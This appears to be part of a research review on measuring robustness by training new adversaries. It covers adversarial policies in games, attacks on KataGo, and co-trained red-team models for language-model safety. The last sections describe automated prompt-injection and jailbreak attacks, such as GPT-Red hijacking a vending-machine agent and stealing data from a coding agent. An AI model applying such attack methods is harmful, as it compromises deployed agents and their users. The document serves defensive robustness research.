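Training with two opponents removed most of this advantage. After 25 million timesteps, the adversaries scored about the same as an ordinary self-play opponent, and after 50 million they scored only slightly higher. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better than two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, so a small population can cover them, while laser tag allows more variation. If so, the number of opponents a defense needs depends on how many distinct strategies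 the game has, which a developer may not know in advance.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested other training methods by training PPO adversaries against frozen agents until the adversaries stopped improving, with three seeds each. Agents trained in a league similar to AlphaStar's lost 94% of games from either side of the playing area. Agents trained with two other methods lost between 90% and 96%. The paper concludes that training methods designed for two players improve robustness, but the agents showed little of it against these adversaries.

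In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), the defender is Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained new adversaries against saved versions of Solly from different points in its training. The adversaries still beat later versions, but they won less, about 0.25 units per round. Part of the decline could be because later versions were harder to learn against, not because they had fewer weaknesses.

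*NashDreamer* uses this method on two games too large for an exact calculation of NashConv. It freezes an agent, trains ten PPO adversaries for each seat, keeps the best one per seat and adds their winnings. Each adversary trains for 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as the longest-trained agents. The sum is a lower bound on NashConv, and the paper warns against comparing it with results from a different training budget.

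In a 13-card bidding game, agents that also trained inside a learned model of the game had a bound of 0.168, compared with 0.356 for agents that used the same algorithm without the model. Win rates in direct matches showed no difference between the two groups, so a tester who relied on those matches would have missed the improvement.

### Telling a robust defender from a failed adversary

When a new adversary loses, either the defender is robust or the adversary's training failed. Running the same attack on an undefended system, with the same budget, helps tell which. Czempin and Gleave's attack failed at first in Simple Push even against ordinary self-play agents, so a hardened agent's survival would not have been evidence of robustness. The attack began to work when they let the players send each other meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore but which gave the adversary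 another way to confuse an imperfect one. It succeeded with 50 or more possible signals and failed with fewer than 25.

The undefended result also shows how much of a good score is due to the defense. In a sumo game between four-legged robots, Guo and colleagues' hardened robot won or tied 98% of games against their adversary, but the original robot had already won or tied 86%.

A true best response must also do at least as well against the defender as any existing opponent, including a copy of the defender. In a symmetric game, an adversary that averages less than a copy would is therefore not a best response. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries won 62% and 45% of games against two humanoid sumo wrestlers, less than ordinary opponents did. Those results are evidence that the search was incomplete, and a tester should report the ordinary opponents' higher win rates instead.

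Varying the seed can reveal an unlucky training run, but every seed may fail if the training method is unsuitable. The same StarCraft agent lost 31% of games to one method and 98% to another. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains large groups of agents from recorded data, therefore searches for a best response with three algorithms and reports the strongest result. In every game, two of the algorithms recovered at least 94% of what the third found. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could have missed the same weakness.

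If the adversary's success is still rising when training ends, the tester should extend the training budget, because the result depends more on the budget than on the defender. *Mean-Field Diffuser* checked that its results changed by less than 1% over the last 50 of 200 rounds of training. But success can also level off because the adversary is stuck. In a Go experiment with nine rounds of attack and defense, Tseng and colleagues found three defenders that seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them. The adversary from the final round beat all three, so the researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

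An adversary can also appear to succeed without finding a weakness. Gleave and colleagues checked for this by testing defenders against opponents that moved at random or not at all. In the runner's game, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's 86% win rate. In a penalty shootout, however, their win rate reached 30% to 50%, so an adversary's wins there are weaker evidence that it has found a weakness.

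Outside zero-sum games, an adversary can lower the defender's score by sabotaging both players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested agents in a game where players collect coins. An ordinary adversary reduced every defender's reward to zero by not collecting any. A modified attack, designed to prevent this self-sabotage, found a real weakness in an agent trained by self-play. The agent relied on the other player moving around it clockwise, and its reward fell from 240 to 4.6 when the adversary did not.

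## Go: three defenses tested with new adversaries

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were less skilled than people, so they might have lost to new adversaries because they played badly. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays better than any human, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each one.

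### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

The adversary first builds a small group where the defender, KataGo, can surround it. KataGo does, and its surrounding stones connect into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. For much of this time, KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost, and it usually loses the game as a result. The name "cyclic attack" refers to the ring of stones, not to strategies that beat each other in a cycle.

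Amateurs easily beat this adversary. They notice the danger and capture the inner group, and the adversary's other moves are too weak to make up for the loss. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues wanted to see this pattern, because an adversary that beat everyone might just have been a better Go player. Against the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures KataGo's group.

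KataGo makes this mistake even though it looks ahead. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then builds a tree of positions that could follow. Each step that extends the tree is called a visit. With one visit per move, KataGo more or less plays the move its network suggests. More visits make it stronger but slower. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to surpass the best humans. A win rate against KataGo therefore means little without the number of visits.

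The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of KataGo's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

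The researchers' first adversary used a simpler attack than the cyclic one. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After they added a rule that restricted passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack.

The adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without retraining. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. These results suggest that the adversary had found a general strategy and not just a lucky sequence of moves.

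### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. The May 2023 network, trained this way, won all 50 games against the original adversary at 32 visits.

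New adversaries did much better. In the table below, "compute" is the total compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defender.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
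| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues summarize the December 2023 result as a rise in win rate from 0% for the old adversary to 92% after retraining. They give no visit count for the 92%, so the 65% at 4,096 visits is more useful. In their introduction, they say the adversary used 8% as much compute as KataGo, but the totals in their appendix (4,476 GPU-days for the adversary and 33,482 for KataGo) give 13%.

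The gift adversary was trained from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but Go's superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the capture, so a group that the adversary had effectively lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the superko rule and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. However, the attack depends on limited search, and its win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

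In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the gift adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 visits, and the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of KataGo's training compute. It won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, and its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training.

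At 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversaries' win rates rose from 47% to 65% to 75% as KataGo received more adversarial training. Each network faced a different adversary, so the increase doesn't show that the training made KataGo weaker. At 65,536 visits, the large-ring adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the adversary trained specifically to beat that network won 27%. The earlier test therefore underestimated the network's weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

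### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Cyclic positions made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training, and its developers had added them by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a heavier, automated defense would do better. In iterated adversarial training, a defender trains against the latest adversary until the defender's win rate levels off. The researchers then freeze the defender and train the adversary to beat it before starting the next round. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The researchers ran nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

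The researchers then played every adversary against every defender. This simplified table for three rounds shows who typically won when the defender used 16 visits.

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| Defender 2 | Defender | Adversary | Adversary |
| Defender 3 | Defender | Defender | Adversary |

Each adversary trained against the defender with the same number, and each defender trained against the adversary one number lower. For example, defender 3 trained against adversary 2 and beat it, then lost to adversary 3. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were exceptions and probably got stuck in training.

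The cells below the diagonal show that defenders kept their resistance to old attacks. Their training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped. The cells above the diagonal show that new attacks also worked on old defenders. Both sides therefore made real progress against past opponents, rather than cycling as players do in rock-paper-scissors when they keep switching to the best response. But the defenders' progress didn't extend to the next adversary.

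The last defender beat adversaries 1 to 8. To test it further, Tseng and colleagues trained the ninth adversary for longer than the others. They also trained two separate adversaries without access to any earlier defender. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary, and the other from the finished cyclic adversary.

| Adversary | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
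|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 26% | not reported | 59% | 42% |
| Separate, from the early version | 5% | 81% | 4% | not reported |
| Separate, from the finished version | 9% | 91% | 5% | not reported |

A tester who ran only the separate adversaries would have concluded that the defense had nearly succeeded if the tests used 4,096 visits, or that it had failed badly if they used 512. The ninth adversary had trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits, but its attack still worked at 65,536, so a serious weakness remained even with a great deal of search.

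The separate adversaries used 600 visits in these games and the defender used 512, so the adversaries might have won just by searching more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search. At 64 visits, these two adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their respective defenders. Even with no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

All the adversaries in this experiment used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the ring's size and position and especially the shape of the group inside it. One of the separate adversaries left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the defender ignored them while its ring was in danger. A person would see these as versions of the same trick, and someone who can stop one can stop the others, but the defenders apparently learned something much narrower about each one.

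The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. By then, the original adversary no longer won any games against KataGo. Someone evaluating KataGo could have found the problem by using an adversary from another project instead of training one. This is a good reason to include adversaries trained against other defenses in a fixed panel.

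### Replacing the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network misjudges rings because of how it counts liberties. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods of points. Such a network could learn to count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu's theory is that this method works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for rings. As a total travels around a ring, the network could count the same liberties again and judge the ring safer than it is.

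According to *Go has been un-solved*, the method would still give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would provide little pressure to learn a better one. The explanation therefore has two parts, the network's design and the shortage of examples where the method fails.

Tseng and colleagues tested the first part by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays slightly worse than the best humans at 32,768 visits and better than them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

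The transformer still fell for the cyclic attack. The researchers retrained the original adversary against it, and the new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the original adversary's training brings the total to 467%. The result is therefore better evidence about what causes the weakness than about how much compute an attacker needs to exploit it.

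Two other results suggest that the transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which amateurs can beat, had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers also built a position by hand on an 11 × 11 board, with a ring of stones and Black winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With the ring intact, the transformer needed 2,048 visits to lower its estimate to 6.5%.

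These results show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but a much deeper transformer or another design might still avoid it. The type of network may also affect how severe the weakness is. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional program with a similar method, and it became vulnerable at a lower level of skill than the transformer did.

A newer defense, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), alternates convolutional and transformer layers in one network. This network and a purely convolutional one both learned from a million games between strong human players. Each then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its 720 games, and the combined network lost 23.91%.

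This is a large improvement against an adversary that neither network had trained against. But the adversary hadn't trained against them either, and Ju and colleagues don't report training a new one to beat the combined network. KataGo reduced the same adversary's win rate to zero and then lost to retrained versions of it, so the 23.91% is weak evidence of how the combined network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

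### Why the weakness persists

Since the convolutional design is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. A program that plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the mistake goes unpunished. This would be a local equilibrium of the kind Czempin and Gleave described.

Self-play probably doesn't fully explain the weakness, though. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games, and it still lost most of its games from positions with a ring. Strong human players may rarely reach such positions, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in both cases. This evidence is only suggestive, because that network was much smaller than KataGo's and may have struggled with these positions for other reasons.

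More examples alone didn't solve the problem either. In the nine-round experiment, almost a fifth of the defender's games were against a cyclic adversary, but the next adversary could still win by changing the shape of the attack. The defenders probably didn't see enough variety. Each adversary started from the previous one, which may have kept the attacks similar. Starting some adversaries from the early version might have made the attacks more varied.

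### What the defenses gained

None of the defenses withstood a new adversary, but they had some benefit. Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness, and the defenses did better on some than on others.

The first is human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer could pause a game at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the person could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when to pause, so the person doesn't have to predict the program's mistakes, but the person isn't told which moves will work.

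By this standard, every defense failed. An amateur who took over at the right moment could stop a cyclic attack almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not giving away the two stones. This definition is useful outside Go because it separates obvious blunders, which show that a program is not human-robust, from losses to a stronger opponent that no person could have prevented, which do not.

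The second is training-compute robustness, the amount of compute needed to train a successful adversary. The defenses improved it at high visit counts. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended network after 2,223 GPU-days of training, while the ninth adversary won only 59% against the last defender after 7,337 GPU-days. The defenses showed little sign of helping at low visit counts. At 256 visits, one of the separate adversaries won over 60% of games against the last defender after about 500 GPU-days, which is less training than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended network.

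It is hard to say how much more training the separate adversaries would have needed to win at high visit counts. Their progress had leveled off, which could mean they had reached their limit. But the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high visit counts. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that more training would not make an attack succeed.

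The third is inference-compute robustness, which measures how quickly a defender's win rate against an adversary rises as the defender uses more compute per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the defender lacks this robustness.

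How much extra search helped depended on the adversary. Searching eight times as much reduced the last defender's losses against one of the separate adversaries from 81% to 4%, but searching sixteen times as much reduced its losses against the ninth adversary only from 59% to 42%. None of the defended programs had strong inference-compute robustness against its strongest adversary, so developers can't rely on extra search to stop every attack.

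The last defender also lost some of its ordinary strength in training. The June 2022 network from which it started won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. The defender was still far better than any human, so this loss may be acceptable, but a report on a defense should include it.

The most encouraging result is that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The fourth adversary alone took 1,195 GPU-days, and the next defender learned to beat it in 12. If researchers could find new attacks with less compute, they could train defenders against many more of them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection might eventually be sufficient.

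They also suggest using training methods that automatically search for a wider range of strategies, such as PSRO, or letting the defender keep learning while adversaries try to exploit it.

### Newer versions of KataGo

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. Its first network of a new, larger type appeared in May 2024, according to its news page. Tseng and colleagues tested a network from the same month but of the older, smaller type, because the larger one would have required changes to their software. More recently, AI Sensei, which offers computer analysis of Go games, announced in *Transformers are here* that KataGo had released networks based on transformers. It reports much stronger analysis and fewer errors in complicated fights.

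Stronger ordinary play doesn't imply that these networks resist cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger during training. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs find difficult. There appears to be no published test of a new adversary against either the larger networks or KataGo's transformers, so the 56% loss rate at 65,536 visits remains the best available evidence of how well KataGo's adversarial training holds up.

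## Language models trained against a co-trained adversary

Most of KataGo's protection against cyclic attacks came from positions that its developers added after other people had found the attacks. Language model developers can automate both finding attacks and defending against them by training one model to write new attacks and another to resist them. In theory, this training ends with a defender that answers every prompt safely, but most of the evidence for the defender's safety comes from fixed benchmarks or from tests against the adversary it trained with.

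### How a training round works

Self-RedTeam, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeats the same short game many times:

1. The adversary receives a seed request, which is either harmful or a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.
2. It rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a disguised request with the same aim, and a harmless seed should become one that looks suspicious but is still harmless.
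3. The defender replies to the rewritten request.
4. A third model, the judge, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.
5. The defender earns or loses points according to these judgments, and the adversary gets the opposite amount.

The score has two parts, one for giving a harmless reply and one for refusing when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the defender's rewards are these:

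| Request | Defender refuses | Defender gives a harmless answer | Defender gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The adversary also gains a bonus if its version of the request matches the seed in being harmful or harmless, and loses points if it doesn't. Without this rule, it could turn every seed into a harmful request, and the defender would get no practice at answering harmless ones. Both sides earn points for using the required format, so the full game is only approximately zero-sum.

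Each side reasons privately before writing. Liu and colleagues found that this private reasoning made the attacks 45.3% more diverse, by a measure that compares sentence meanings, and reduced refusals of harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues extend co-training to multi-turn conversations, so the adversary can respond to what the defender has said.

### One model, two models or two adapters

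In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both the adversary and the defender, depending on its instructions, so every update changes both. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weakens the adversary.

Their argument starts from the training update. If r is the defender's reward for one exchange, the combined update moves the shared weights in proportion to

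r × (∇log P(reply | attack) − ∇log P(attack)),

where ∇log P(text) is the direction that makes the model more likely to write that text. When the defender resists, r is positive, so the model becomes more likely to write that reply and less likely to write that attack. When an attack succeeds, the signs reverse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model learns to avoid writing attacks it can already resist without discovering stronger ones, and that the two halves of the update collide and leave it mediocre at both roles.

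The first part of this argument doesn't depend on sharing weights, since an adversary with its own weights would also become less likely to repeat attacks that fail. Sharing adds interference, because a change meant to improve the defender's replies may also alter how the adversary writes. The amount of interference depends on how much the same weights control both tasks, which we can't determine from the equation.

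One way to avoid the problem is to train two complete models. According to La Malfa and colleagues, MAGIC, a 2026 method from Wen and colleagues, separates the roles but still updates all the weights, which requires much more memory. Their own method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes one base model and trains a small adapter for each role. An adapter is a set of extra weights that adjusts the base model's behavior. The larger type they tried adds 250 million parameters to a 14-billion-parameter model, or about 1.8%. Training isn't always stable, and some runs ended up producing nonsense.

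### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simpler version of the game, if the adversary and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. In this version, the judge gives each exchange a single score between −1 and 1. Safe replies score 0 or more, unsafe ones score below 0, and a plain refusal always scores 0.

At equilibrium, no prompt makes the defender average less than 0. The defender can always refuse and score 0, so its overall average must be at least 0. If it averaged less than 0 on some prompt, the adversary could do better by sending that prompt every time, which can't happen at equilibrium.

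This guarantee is strong because it covers prompts the adversary never sent in training, but it holds only if the equilibrium is global. At a local equilibrium, the adversary could still gain by switching to a very different prompt. The guarantee also relies on the judge to decide what is safe, so it doesn't rule out harmful replies that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and for such a defender the proof limits the average score on each prompt, not the score of each reply. If nine replies in ten scored 0.5 and the tenth scored −1, the average would be 0.35, which satisfies the theorem even though one reply in ten is unsafe. La Malfa and colleagues assume that no safe reply to a malicious prompt scores above 0. Under that assumption, any chance of an unsafe reply would make the average negative, so the theorem rules out unsafe replies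 to those prompts.

#### Always refusing is also an equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful defender. Suppose the defender refuses everything and the adversary sends only malicious prompts. The defender scores 0 and can't improve, because no reply to a malicious prompt scores higher. The adversary can't improve either, because a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt. This is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium when the adversary sends only malicious prompts to an ideal defender, which refuses them but would answer harmless prompts helpfully. Because the adversary never sends harmless prompts, the two defenders get identical scores and training doesn't favor the better one.

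The objection is correct for the game in the theorem, but Self-RedTeam trains on a different game, in which always refusing is not an equilibrium. Self-RedTeam's rewards penalize refusing harmless requests, and about half of its seeds are harmless. In the table of rewards above, a defender that always refuses earns 0 on a harmless request, when it could earn 2 by answering. If the adversary sends any harmless requests, the defender therefore does better by answering them. If the adversary sends none, it does better by starting to send them, because that lowers the defender's reward from 2 to 0.

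Self-RedTeam made models only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes such requests, it lowered the share that models answered by less than three percentage points at every model size.

#### Has any training run reached equilibrium?

No finished training run is known to have reached the equilibrium that the theorem requires. Confirming that a run had reached it would mean finding the adversary's best response among all possible prompts. Unlike in poker, this calculation isn't feasible, because there are too many prompts.

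There are also reasons to expect training to stop short of an equilibrium. Gradient updates can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, even in a game where each player only picks a number. The training method penalizes a model for drifting too far from its original behavior, which limits the strategies the adversary can adopt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to achieve and present the theorem mainly as motivation for their method.

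Showing that a run has *not* reached equilibrium is much easier, because it takes only one prompt that reliably produces an unsafe reply, according to the judge used in training. Self-RedTeam's finished models still give unsafe replies to many prompts in public benchmarks. The benchmarks may not score replies exactly as the training judge does, but that difference is unlikely to explain such high failure rates.

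### Results on outside benchmarks

La Malfa and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, using versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three public sets of adversarial prompts. DAN is named after a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, and HarmBench covers many kinds of harmful request.

| Model size | Benchmark | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
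|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| 3 billion | DAN | 67.7 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
| 3 billion | HarmBench | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| 7 billion | WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | DAN | 61.3 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| 7 billion | HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 14 billion | WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| 14 billion | DAN | 64.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| 14 billion | HarmBench | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

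Neither adversary wrote these attacks, so the improvements are evidence that co-training helps against unfamiliar attacks. Liu and colleagues also found that co-training led to 65.5% higher robustness on WildJailbreak than training on attacks from a fixed adversary. An adversary trained against a changing defender wrote attacks 21.8% more diverse than those of an adversary trained against a fixed defender.

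WildJailbreak is a weaker test than it looks because both methods took their seeds from its training portion. Even so, most of its attacks succeeded against every trained model. All three benchmarks are also fixed, so they can't measure what an adversary would achieve by adapting to the new defenders.

Separate adapters did much better than Self-RedTeam on all three benchmarks with the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, but worse on two of the three with the 14-billion-parameter model. Perhaps a larger model has enough capacity to play both roles without much interference, in which case sharing is mainly a problem for small models.

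But the methods also differ in how much of the model they change. Self-RedTeam retrains all the weights, which lowered the smallest model's average accuracy on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%. With separate adapters, accuracy was 73.8%. Retraining all the weights may have damaged the small model generally, which could explain its weaker defense. Comparing one shared adapter with two separate ones would isolate the effect of sharing.

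### What the tournament can and can't show

La Malfa and colleagues also ran a small cross-play tournament. Each method's adversary rewrote 100 harmful requests and sent them to the other method's defender of the same size. A language model judged whether each reply substantially helped with the request. In a separate test, both adversaries attacked the base model, which had no adversarial training.

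| Size | Adversary | Success against the base model | Success against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Self-RedTeam | 18% | 6% |
| 3 billion | Separate adapters | 35% | 17% |
| 7 billion | Self-RedTeam | 9% | 6% |
| 7 billion | Separate adapters | 24% | 18% |

In the tournament, the adversaries with their own adapters succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, compared with 6% for Self-RedTeam's. These numbers alone don't establish La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that Self-RedTeam's defender is "markedly more permissive", because the two defenders faced different adversaries. The adversaries with their own adapters were also about two to three times as successful against the base model as Self-RedTeam's, so stronger attacks, rather than a weaker defender, may explain much of the difference in the tournament.

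The base-model results allow a fairer comparison, assuming that each adversary attacked a base model of its own size. With 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's defender cut the unfamiliar adversary's success rate by about half, from 35% to 17%, and the adapter-trained defender cut it by two-thirds, from 18% to 6%. Both defenders therefore gained some resistance to an adversary they hadn't trained with. With 7 billion parameters, the rates fell from 24% to 18% and from 9% to 6%. With only 100 requests per test, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

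The tournament didn't test either defender against its own adversary, so its results can't show whether either one overfit. Suppose Self-RedTeam's adversary, which succeeded 18% of the time against the base model, succeeded 9% of the time against its own 3-billion-parameter defender. Its success rate would have fallen by half, about as much as the unfamiliar adversary's did, and there would be no sign of overfitting. If it succeeded only 1% of the time, its success rate would have fallen far more than the unfamiliar adversary's, which would suggest that the defender had overfit.

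Even the complete matrix would be a fairly easy test, because both adversaries started from the same family of models and used seeds from the same source. The adapter-trained adversaries wrote longer attacks with more varied wording, but La Malfa and colleagues found that both methods' attacks had broadly similar meanings. An adversary built from another base model would be less familiar to both defenders.

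### GPT-Red, claim by claim

OpenAI has used an automated adversary, GPT-Red, on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a varied set of defender models at the same time. This took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs (the later stages of training, which teach a general model to behave as its developers intend). GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, mostly prompt injections. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and for completing their original tasks, so refusing everything was not a good strategy.

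GPT-5.6, the model family OpenAI released in July 2026, was not among these defenders. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red still counts as a co-trained adversary in a test, because GPT-5.6 met its attacks during training. The order also favors the defender, because GPT-Red's weights never changed in response to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt only during a test, by observing the replies and adjusting its attempts. As in the rock-paper-scissors example where training stops just after the defender's turn, GPT-5.6 should do well against GPT-Red whether or not it has become robust in general.

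#### The 0.05% failure rate

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, had a 0.05% failure rate in unfamiliar environments against GPT-Red, the adversary it had trained with. This is strong evidence that the model learned to resist GPT-Red in new settings, but weak evidence about how it would perform against other adversaries.

The figure also covers only direct injections, and indirect ones matter more for a model that works on its own. In August, OpenAI added results for indirect injections to its system card, which describes a model's safety testing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates as 3.77% against Sol and, for the two smaller models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol therefore failed about 75 times as often against indirect injections as against direct ones from the same adversary.

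An average over many attacks can also hide a type that succeeds much more often. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the rate could still be far above 0.05%, even though OpenAI already knew about this class of attack.

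#### The 84% success rate

GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model, so the comparison doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks. It does show that GPT-Red's skill carries over to new situations, because the scenarios differed from those used to train it.

Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including canceling another customer's order. In a test with ten held-out scenarios, GPT-Red also stole data from a coding agent in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to act as an adversary.

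GPT-5.6's low failure rate is more impressive against a strong adversary, since weak attacks can't explain it. But these results don't show how GPT-5.6 would perform against an equally strong adversary it had never trained against.

#### Tests with other attacks

Results for GPT-5.6 on attacks from other sources are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on an older, fixed set of known injections that reach the model through search results and other tools. Sol resisted 91.0% of them, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4, but still failed on the other 9%.

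The same card reports a jailbreak test in which adversaries used strategies from OpenAI's internal testing and could adapt over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different goals, so a defense against one may not help with the other. But if the 0.05% measured general robustness, we would expect GPT-5.6 Sol to have done better than GPT-5.5 on this test. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still revising the test.

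#### The missing test

Wallace and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI could freeze GPT-5.6 and resume training GPT-Red against it, then start a second adversary from an earlier version of GPT-Red to look for different attacks. Retraining can expose weaknesses that the old adversary missed. KataGo's May 2023 network, for example, won every game against the old cyclic adversary but lost almost half its games to a retrained one.

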